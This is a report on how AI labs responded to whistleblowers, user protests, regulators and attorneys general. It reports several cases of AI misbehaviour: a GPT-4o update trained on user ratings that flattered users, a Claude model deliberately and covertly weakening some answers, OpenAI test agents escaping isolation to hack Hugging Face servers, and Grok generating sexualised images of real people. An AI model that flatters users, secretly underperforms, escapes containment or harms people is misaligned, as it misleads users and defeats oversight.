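The *Washington Post* and Senator Charles Grassley's office made the whistleblowers' follow-up letter to the SEC public in July. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictions, and how many employees had asked permission to speak to federal authorities since 2023. The SEC replied to the complaint, but the *Washington Post* could not establish whether the SEC had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). OpenAI maintained that it had never barred anyone from going to regulators.

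In October 2024, OpenAI addressed the allegation in a three-page policy, telling staff that it did not prohibit anyone from filing complaints with the SEC or any other enforcement agency, or from giving those agencies documents (OpenAI, 2024). The timing and wording suggest that the complaint and the senator's questions influenced the policy, although OpenAI did not cite them.

The policy was less useful to someone worried about a risk that broke no law. It promised a "fair, accurate, and timely" investigation of misconduct, including breaches of AI safety rules, but complaints about a product launch or research plan went to the team responsible for it. An employee who thought a launch was dangerous but within the rules could end up complaining to the people who had planned it.

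### The campaign to publish whistleblowing policies

For more than a year, OpenAI was the only leading lab with a public whistleblowing policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded in 2024, tried to get the others to publish theirs. On 30 July 2025, it began a campaign called *Publish Your Policies*, with more than 30 supporters including Transparency International and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, according to WIN (2025), an international network of whistleblowing groups.

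AIWI asked companies to publish their whistleblowing policies so that employees and lawyers could look for gaps. It then wanted them to publish evidence of how the policies worked, such as the number of reports and how many people suffered retaliation after making one. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54 percent published whistleblowing statistics. It also quotes an anonymous AI employee who did not know the company's procedures well and felt uncomfortable asking about them. A published policy would let such a person read the rules without alerting a manager.

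One company responded with a cease-and-desist letter. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, would not name the company because he still hoped to work with it.

In December 2025, Anthropic published its policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. On 12 January 2026, OpenAI replaced its three-page policy on raising concerns with a 13-page one. AIWI had sent OpenAI a critique of the old version. According to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (AIWI, 2026), the new version wholly or partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But OpenAI told AIWI that it had started the revision before receiving the critique, so it might have made some of the same improvements anyway.

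### How the two policies compare

| | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns covered | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that its AI could cause harm | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| People covered | Employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services | Mainly employees and board members; apparently also research partners |
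| Who handles a report | Compliance team, with subject experts for AI safety concerns | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns that officer |
| Statistics on use and outcomes | None published | None published regularly; policy promises monitoring and reviews |

OpenAI's whistleblowing policy is broader than Anthropic's. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that Anthropic handles misconduct outside its published policy under separate policies that it had not made public. Anthropic went further than OpenAI on checking whether its system works, by promising internal and external reviews. It has also informally shared some information about the system's use with METR. In March 2026, Anthropic posted an updated version of its policy, which added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something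 might be a breach.

Both companies handle reports largely in-house. Anthropic sends them to an executive responsible for its safety framework. OpenAI gave its compliance team a central role, which partly answered AIWI's objection that company lawyers had too much control. The compliance team can pass a safety concern to senior leaders or to a board committee, but employees have no stated right to appeal to that committee themselves.

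OpenAI's new deadlines are also limited in scope. The company aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days, but the section on AI safety concerns sets no deadline and describes the process as less than a formal investigation.

The policy also does not protect most leaks. Staff may go to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first, but OpenAI (2026) lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information, "including media leaks", as misconduct that colleagues should report. An appendix for the European Union recognises limited cases in which the law protects public disclosure. An American employee who gave a reporter a document like the old exit agreement could still face discipline, unless the law protected the disclosure.

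OpenAI had described its protection as broader two months earlier. The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they protected disclosures to outsiders such as regulators, journalists and civil-society groups if internal channels failed. OpenAI chose the answer that indicated full protection, but added a note that mentioned only government agencies.

### Google, Meta and xAI

In January 2026, AIWI reported that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published their whistleblowing policies. Google in effect disputes this, since it told the Future of Life Institute that its code of conduct was public and that several internal policies also covered whistleblowing. It claimed to offer stronger deadlines than OpenAI did at the time, including a right to go to regulators if the company missed them. Outsiders cannot check this claim because only employees can read the internal policies.

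xAI explained in July 2025 that it kept its policy private because the policy applied only to its own employees, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). By November, xAI said that the policy explicitly covered only violations of laws and regulations. It would therefore offer little to the kind of employee who signed the "Right to Warn" letter.

Meta has taken a harder line. It used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, from promoting her critical book about the company. A British member of parliament said that she faced a $50,000 fine for each breach of the resulting order. Meta replied that she had signed the non-disparagement agreement voluntarily. Her dispute was not about AI, but it shows what OpenAI could have tried to do with its own former staff. Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, answered Transformer's questions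 about publishing a policy.

### Campaigners or new laws

AIWI described Anthropic as the first major lab to publish a whistleblowing policy without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. There was clearly no scandal, but Anthropic published the policy only weeks before California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to AIWI, the law requires an anonymous reporting channel, monthly updates to the person who reported, quarterly reports to the company's officers and directors, and a yearly notice telling staff their rights.

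European rules pushed in the same direction. The EU's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, including the AI Act. The Act's code of practice lists publishing a whistleblowing policy as one way a company can keep workers informed.

These laws probably influenced the contents of OpenAI's revised policy more than the campaign did. OpenAI issued the policy 11 days after SB 53 took effect, and it links to the law and directs staff to the California attorney general's hotline. Its European appendix cites the directive by number. The policy does not explicitly commit OpenAI to several things that SB 53 requires, including the monthly updates, though OpenAI may provide them in practice.

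The laws do less to explain why a company would publish its policy. SB 53 requires notice to employees, and the European code only suggests publication. Google and xAI accepted the same part of the code and faced the same demand from the campaign, yet had not published full policies. OpenAI and Anthropic probably differed because of their own circumstances. OpenAI first published after a damaging row over its contracts. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 and told the Future of Life Institute that autumn that it expected to share more soon. The campaign may have encouraged Anthropic to act when it did, but it did not persuade less willing companies.

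### What staff still risk

Staff may be unsure whether they will face retaliation even when their company forbids it. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger legislation, point out that retaliation is almost impossible to prove in such a case. In October, after further dismissals at OpenAI, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argued that these dismissals exposed the risks of leaving companies to supervise themselves.

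Employees who report concerns internally also risk retaliation. According to AIWI, 95 percent of retaliation in cases documented by the SEC fell on people who had first reported inside their company. That figure overstates the difference in risk, because most whistleblowers report internally first. But a company can only retaliate over a complaint it knows about. The US Supreme Court has also ruled that the main anti-retaliation protection in American securities law does not cover people who report only internally.

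SB 53 fills part of the gap, but Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of workers the law protects. Its special protections cover employees responsible for managing critical safety risks, so a colleague in another department who noticed the same danger might not qualify. OpenAI does not limit its anonymous channel to such employees.

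The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that lobbied against bills containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress had not passed it as of August 2026.

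## Reversals after protest by users and developers

Customers can criticise a lab without risking their jobs or shares, and they can take their business to a rival. When enough of them object at once, the lab may back down within days. In June 2026, Anthropic apologised for secretly weakening some answers from its Claude Fable 5 model and promised to tell users whenever the restriction applied. OpenAI reversed two decisions about its GPT-4o model in 2025, and Meta took down the public demo of its science model Galactica in 2022. These companies changed little beyond what users had complained about, and one of OpenAI's reversals brought back a model with known safety problems.

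### The hidden restriction in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters against misuse. If a user asked for help with hacking or advanced biology, for example, a filter could pass the request to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user of the switch.

Anthropic handled requests about advanced AI development differently. On page 13 of Fable's 319-page system card, the safety document published with the model, it wrote that Fable would give less effective help with this work and that the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". The safeguards covered tasks such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train a large model across many computers. In the same passage, reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

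Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful. The company listed three possible methods: altering the user's request, adjusting the model's internal calculations as it wrote, and applying a small amount of extra training. Some news reports wrongly described the practice as a secret switch to Opus.

Jonathon Ready, a software developer, objected the same day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), which described training a ranking model for a small travel app. If Fable gave bad advice on such a project, a developer could not tell whether the model had made a mistake, the problem had no solution or the restriction had taken effect.

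Within hours, many others had joined in, including AI safety experts who usually supported Anthropic, as well as some of its former employees, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the researcher Nathan Lambert called a model that secretly becomes less intelligent "categorically misaligned". He asked why Anthropic had not used a filter and a visible downgrade, as it did for biology. Critics also worried that academics would be unable to reliably measure the model's abilities, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

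### What Anthropic changed

Late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic announced that it would make the restriction visible. It apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff," and revised the system card the next day.

| | Original version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Work restricted | Advanced AI development | The same |
| In Anthropic's apps | Fable gives a weakened answer | Opus answers instead |
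| For developers using the API | Fable gives a weakened answer | Refusal by default; developers can opt to have Opus answer |
| What the user learns | Nothing | Which model answered, or why the request was refused |
| Anthropic's estimate of traffic affected | About 0.03% | None given |

The protest led Anthropic to stop hiding the restriction, but the company kept it in place. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic still argued that Fable could help other developers build dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but the people it worried about most were the least likely to obey. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (2026), the company also wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their AI chips. Willison welcomed the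 change but thought Anthropic should drop these refusals entirely.

Anthropic hid the filter because people who can tell they have triggered one can reword the request until it gets through. A visible filter therefore has to block a wider range of requests. A hidden filter can be narrower, and Anthropic could release it sooner. The company warned that the visible version would block more harmless requests.

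thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepted this reasoning but thought the secrecy did more damage than it prevented. Out of a million requests, the hidden filter might weaken 300, while a visible one might downgrade 3,000. But if users suspected sabotage in even 3 percent of cases, they would doubt 30,000 answers. The research firm SemiAnalysis, for instance, complained that Fable was degrading its work on running AI models efficiently, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026). While the restriction was hidden, the firm had no way to confirm that it was the cause.

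The critics deserve nearly all the credit for the reversal. Anthropic acted within two days, admitted a mistake and adopted the remedy Lambert had suggested, although it already had the same arrangement for biology and hacking. It had also filed confidentially to go public that month, which may have made it more eager to end the dispute.

The critics knew about the restriction only because Anthropic had disclosed it. Users would have struggled to notice that three answers in 10,000 were slightly weaker, and would probably have blamed any bad ones on ordinary error. A lab that kept quiet about a similar restriction might therefore avoid a protest. That gives companies a reason to leave awkward details out of their system cards, unless the law requires disclosure or employees are likely to leak them.

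### Other complaints about the same release

Users also complained that Fable's biology filter was far too sensitive. Understanding AI found that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after the release. Anthropic took longer to address this because it had to make the filter more accurate without letting dangerous requests through. In August it cut biology blocks by about 85 percent but continued to bar work in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The complaints may have hastened the work, but Anthropic had said at the launch that it would make its filters more precise.

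The June reversal did not help customers who objected to Anthropic storing their data. Anthropic kept prompts and answers for up to 30 days to run its new filters, and for up to two years if it flagged a violation. Microsoft restricted its staff's use of Fable for this reason, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. Even a customer this large did not get Anthropic to change the rule that week, probably because the filters depended on the stored data.

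### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI had faced a similar backlash in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, made it praise almost anything. Users posted screenshots of it applauding absurd business ideas and congratulating someone who claimed to have stopped taking their medication. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

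OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in two posts over the following week. During training, it scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more answers like those that score well. For this update, it had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the new score had weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

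Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and a small group of users seemed to like the new version. None of the tests used to approve a launch measured flattery. OpenAI released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI then announced that problems with a model's personality or honesty could block future launches, even if the evidence came only from testers' impressions. It also said it would add tests for flattery, invite some users to try new versions early, and announce even minor updates.

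At least one of these promises produced a publicly visible result. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it reported that flattering replies had fallen from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent on prompts designed to provoke them. Outsiders could not check whether testers' impressions now carried more weight in the company's decisions. Users deserve most of the credit for the speed of the withdrawal, and much of the credit for the new tests, since OpenAI presented them as lessons from the episode.

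### The return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT's menu without advance notice. Many users found GPT-5 colder. Some had built their work around the old model, and others said they had lost a friend. A fault in the system that chose between versions of GPT-5 also made GPT-5 seem less capable on its first day.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within about a day to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. By 12 August it was on their standard menu again, and Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal. Free users did not get it back.

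This time, public pressure worked against safety. Three days before it launched GPT-5, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The people most attached to GPT-4o had the strongest reasons to protest, and they may have included some of those most at risk. That doesn't make the protest unreasonable, because many subscribers preferred GPT-4o's writing or needed time to adapt. But OpenAI restored a model with a known weakness because customers wanted it, much as it had trained the April update to please them.

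OpenAI later tried to reduce the risk without removing the model. In September 2025, it began using a GPT-5 model to answer some emotionally sensitive messages that users had sent to GPT-4o. Users protested again, partly because ChatGPT did not say which model had answered unless they asked. OpenAI defended the switch as a safety measure and kept it.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, and that complaints from GPT-4o's supporters had led it to give newer models a warmer tone and more personality settings. The 0.1 percent figure understates the model's following, because only paying customers could choose it. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of paying users. Supporters, whose August protest had kept the model available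 for six more months, protested again and signed petitions, but OpenAI retired it as planned.

### Galactica

The same kind of protest had worked before ChatGPT existed. On 15 November 2022, Meta put online a demonstration of Galactica, a model it had trained on millions of scientific papers and other reference material. Meta said Galactica could summarise research, solve maths problems and write encyclopedia-style articles. Scientists quickly found that it invented papers, sometimes attributing them to real researchers, and wrote a confident article on the history of bears in space. Meta took the demonstration down on the third day.

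Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed people for "casually misusing" Galactica. Meta had warned users that the model could make things up, and left it available for researchers to download. The protest ended public access through a website but did not establish a rule that a model must be reliable before release. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which also invented references, and kept it online. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a general chatbot, while Meta had promoted Galactica as a tool for science, where an invented source does obvious harm.

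### The ban on cruelty to Claude

Anthropic did not reverse course in a later dispute. In October 2026, it announced that from 12 November it would prohibit sustained and needless abuse of its models. The rule exempted ordinary frustration, research and fiction. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) reported that critics warned the rule would encourage people to treat software as though it had human feelings, and that the policy left unclear how Anthropic would judge borderline conversations.

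Anthropic is not known to have withdrawn or narrowed the ban by early December, when the argument was still going on. TechSpot reported that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI business, had called the protection of models' welfare "very dangerous", arguing that models trained to believe their welfare mattered would be hard to control.

Anthropic had much less reason to give way than it had in June. Few customers want to abuse a chatbot at length, so the rule barely affects the people who pay for Claude. The rule's critics object to an idea about what AI models are, and they have no example as striking as a screenshot of ChatGPT praising a terrible plan. A small change would not satisfy them, because they want Anthropic to abandon the reasoning behind the rule. They would have a stronger case if Anthropic wrongly banned a novelist or researcher.

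### Why some protests worked within days

In the successful protests, the fault was easy to show and the company had a remedy ready. Critics could point to screenshots of GPT-4o and Galactica, the missing entry on ChatGPT's menu, or Anthropic's own description of its hidden restriction. OpenAI could return to an earlier version of GPT-4o in April and switch the old model back on in August, Meta could close the Galactica website, and Anthropic could extend a system it already used for biology.

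The threat of losing customers helps explain the reversals at OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Meta's, since Meta charged nothing for Galactica. The threat was probably strongest in August 2025, when ChatGPT subscribers could cancel at the end of the month and OpenAI restored GPT-4o only to people who paid. Fable's users had less choice, since thezvi and other reviewers considered it the best public model. But many of the angriest users were AI researchers and developers, whose opinions influence which models other people buy and where talented engineers want to work.

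## Complaints taken up by regulators and attorneys general

A regulator or a US state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can demand a lab's records, restrict its service or take it to court. OpenAI gave way to both. It changed ChatGPT within a month of an Italian order in 2023, and in 2025, while two attorneys general were reviewing its plan to end nonprofit control of its business, it dropped the plan. But an authority can enforce only the laws it is responsible for, and critics often want more than those laws cover. When Britain's data regulator upheld a complaint about DeepMind's use of hospital records, its ruling bound the hospital, not DeepMind.

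### DeepMind and the Royal Free hospital

In September 2015, London's Royal Free hospital trust agreed to share about 1.6 million partial patient records with DeepMind, which Google had bought the year before. According to Inside Privacy, the records contained identifiable information on people who had come for treatment in the previous five years. DeepMind used them to test Streams, an app that warns doctors and nurses when a patient may have acute kidney injury.

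In April 2016, the magazine *New Scientist* revealed that the agreement covered far more than kidney tests, including details of HIV infections, drug overdoses and abortions. Hal Hodson, who wrote the article, and the legal scholar Julia Powles published a longer critique in an academic journal in March 2017. British hospitals can generally share records without asking patients if the purpose is those patients' own care. Powles and Hodson argued that this rule could not justify the transfer, because most of the people in the records had never had a kidney injury and many were no longer patients. DeepMind and the hospital replied that the paper misrepresented their work.

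The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data-protection law, ruled on 3 July 2017 that the Royal Free had broken the Data Protection Act (ICO, *Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust*, 2017). Among other shortcomings, the hospital had not adequately told patients about the test, according to the ICO announcement reprinted in WiredGov's *Royal Free* (2017).

The ICO did not fine the hospital. It asked the trust to sign an undertaking, a formal written promise, with four parts listed in Patient Safety Learning's *Royal Free* (2017):

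- establish a proper legal basis for the project and any future trials
- explain how it would keep patients' information confidential in future trials
- assess the effects on privacy
- commission an audit of the trial, which the ICO could publish

Streams could keep using the data in the meantime, as A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* notes.

None of these duties fell on DeepMind. Data-protection law places most responsibility on the "controller", which decides what personal data is for, and much less on a "processor", which handles it on the controller's behalf. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that an independent review had cleared DeepMind because it was only a processor. Powles and Hodson had argued that DeepMind had too much influence over the project to be only a processor.

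DeepMind nevertheless changed some of its practices. In 2016, after the *New Scientist* article, it appointed a panel of outside reviewers and replaced the original agreement with a more detailed contract, which it published. On the day of the ICO's ruling, it admitted that it had underestimated how complex the health service and its rules on patient data were. The press deserves more of the credit than the regulator, since the main changes came before the ruling and the ICO had not ordered them. But the ICO's investigation was already under way and may have made DeepMind more willing to act.

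In November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google, and the panel of reviewers was disbanded. DeepMind had earlier promised never to connect patient data with Google accounts or products, and Powles accused it of breaking that promise. The company replied that hospitals would still control the data. Google took over the hospital contracts in 2019 and announced in 2021 that it was retiring Streams. A claim on behalf of the 1.6 million patients failed in the High Court in 2023 and again on appeal in 2024.

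### ChatGPT in Italy

The Italian case began with a bug in ChatGPT that, on 20 March 2023, let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation that also covered concerns many privacy experts shared: OpenAI had trained its models on large amounts of personal data without telling the people concerned, ChatGPT made false statements about real people, and nothing stopped young children from using it.

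On 30 March, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, imposed an "immediate temporary limitation" on ChatGPT, which the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) calls unprecedented. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets a national authority stop a company from processing personal data during an investigation. The order covered the data of people in Italy. OpenAI could not run the chatbot there without processing that data, so it blocked Italian users.

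In April, the Garante listed what OpenAI had to do before it would lift the order. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after making several changes:

- It published an explanation of what personal data it used for training.
- It gave people in Europe, including those who had never used ChatGPT, a form to object to that use.
- It let people ask for the deletion of false information about them, though it said that correcting the information was not technically possible.
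- It asked Italian users to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's consent.

The Garante deserves most of the credit for these changes. OpenAI made them within a month, to meet published conditions, while it was losing Italian users every day. The company also extended the objection form to the rest of Europe, where no authority had stopped the service. The age check was weak because a child could give a false answer, and the Garante still expected OpenAI to develop a better one.

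The authority had much less success when it tried to punish OpenAI for its earlier conduct. In a decision dated 2 November 2024 and announced that December, it fined the company €15 million for training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and failing to inform users, as ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported. It also ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period.

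The Court of Rome suspended the Italian Data Protection Authority's decision against OpenAI in March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on 18 March 2026. Judgment 4153/2026 cancelled the EUR 15 million fine, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*. Wilson Sonsini's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026) notes that the judgment also ended the order to run a media campaign.

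ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the judge decided the case entirely on jurisdiction and did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European base normally leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such base in March 2023, so any national authority could act against it, but it set one up in Ireland in February 2024, before the Garante issued its fine.

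The temporary order therefore achieved far more than the fine. It took effect at once and gave OpenAI a reason to settle quickly, while the fine came 19 months later and a court then annulled it. The annulment did not cover the 2023 orders, and OpenAI still lets people object to the use of their data for training. But it remains undecided in Italy whether it was lawful to train ChatGPT on Italians' personal data.

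### OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In 2019, it set up a business to raise money from investors, but the nonprofit's board controlled the business and investors' profits were capped.

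In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The new company would run OpenAI's operations. The nonprofit would own shares in it and fund charitable work in areas such as health and education.

Two groups of critics opposed OpenAI's plan to convert to a for-profit, with different aims. Charities and labour groups, led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, were mainly concerned about money. On 9 April 2025, a coalition of about 60 members petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to intervene, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). They wanted OpenAI to hand over the full value of its charitable assets to independent nonprofits, as the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on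 California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* explains. Earlier conversions of nonprofit health insurers in California had set a precedent by creating large independent foundations.

The other group wanted the nonprofit to keep control. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counted more than 30 signatories to its letter, including nine former OpenAI employees. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) argued that no amount of money would serve the charity's purpose as well as control of a leading AI company. It quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling Congress in 2023 that the structure kept the company focused on its mission.

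Both groups wrote to attorneys general because these officials supervise charities. California's attorney general can act to protect charitable assets held in the state. Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, represents the people a Delaware charity is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Either could have gone to court to block the plan.

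On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control. The company said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general (OpenAI, 2025). Jennings's office also says the change followed "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta.

The attorneys general probably deserve most of the credit, because they could have stopped the restructuring and OpenAI publicly acknowledged their part in its decision. Jennings began her review in October 2024 in response to news of the plan, and Bonta's office was already questioning OpenAI by January 2025, as The Markup (2025) reported. The open letters therefore cannot have started the inquiries, but they did give the officials legal arguments and showed that blocking the plan would have public support.

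OpenAI had other reasons to change course. Elon Musk, one of its founders, was suing to stop the restructuring, as Fortune (2025) noted, and had led an unsolicited bid for the nonprofit's assets that February. That month, according to the *Financial Times*, OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit that could help fend off a takeover. Nonprofit control therefore also protected OpenAI's leaders from Musk.

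### What the critics got

The May announcement did not define "control". Not For Private Gain (2025) warned a week later that a controlling shareholder can normally do little more than choose a company's directors. Those directors would still have to balance the mission against profit. The group asked that the new company's founding document put the mission first and that the nonprofit have the power to dismiss directors and executives.

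Negotiations continued until October, when Bonta signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General's office, 2025) with OpenAI and Jennings issued a statement of no objection on similar terms. The table, which draws on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), compares the outcome with what the two groups of critics had asked for.

| What critics asked for | Did they get it? | Outcome in October 2025 |
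|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit keeps control | Partly | It appoints the company's directors and can halt a model's release, but no longer manages the business |
| Mission comes before profit | Partly | Only in decisions on safety and security |
| Attorneys general can enforce the mission | Partly | They can enforce the nonprofit's duties and the terms agreed with OpenAI |
| Most directors are independent | Yes | Required, although the company's board judges who is independent |
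| OpenAI keeps its promise to stop competing with, and help, a safety-conscious project close to building AGI | Partly | The company adopted the charter containing the promise, but not in its founding document |
| Investors' profits stay capped | No | The nonprofit got 26 percent of the company, and more shares if their price rises tenfold within 15 years |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | No | The nonprofit has no special right to it |
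| Independent nonprofits receive the full value of the charity's assets | No | OpenAI's own nonprofit keeps its stake |

The nonprofit's strongest power lies with its Safety and Security Committee, which can order precautions or stop a release even if a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. When the company's directors deal with safety, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. Not For Private Gain had requested a similar rule in May, but for all decisions, including lobbying.

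The agreement also requires senior executives to be available to meet California Attorney General Bonta's office every quarter, and the nonprofit to give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of the company's mission. A San Francisco court would settle any dispute, and neither side can end the agreement alone. OpenAI, which was facing lawsuits over harm to minors, also promised to keep reducing risks to teenagers.

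The main weakness is that nearly the same people sit on both boards, so the nonprofit's directors are supposed to supervise decisions they made as directors of the company. The agreement gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, did not sit on the company's board. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain still thought the restructuring harmed the mission, but called the final version a substantial improvement on the original plan.

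### The agreement after a year

OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for a second separate director. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the deal, pointed out that the other nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sat on both boards.

The charities also kept campaigning over money, and in May 2026 they asked Bonta to reopen the agreement and commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). They cited evidence from the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Delaware had hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal, but a commentary in Fortune (2026) complained that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the nonprofit received fair value.

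In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported in November that Delaware had also served a subpoena.

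On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued both the nonprofit and the company. According to his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when told by Hugging Face. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. It adds that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give investigators details of all the incidents.

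Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that every major lab faces the same problem and that since the attack it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

Bonta brought the case under laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which would have applied whatever structure OpenAI had chosen. The 2025 agreement gave the safety committee the power to demand precautions but did not specify how OpenAI should contain a model during tests. The agreement may help Bonta obtain information, but it did not prevent the kind of accident that the nonprofit's critics had feared. The lawsuit is at an early stage and has not yet forced OpenAI to do anything.

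### Grok's sexualised images of real people

In late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, to undress people in photographs. A user could reply to a woman's photo with a request to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week ending 1 January. It found that 53 percent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81 percent of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse material, said Grok had also produced sexualised images of children, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026).

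*Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that the British regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to respond. On 12 January, Ofcom opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to protect British users from illegal content. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue and, in serious cases, ask a court to block its service.

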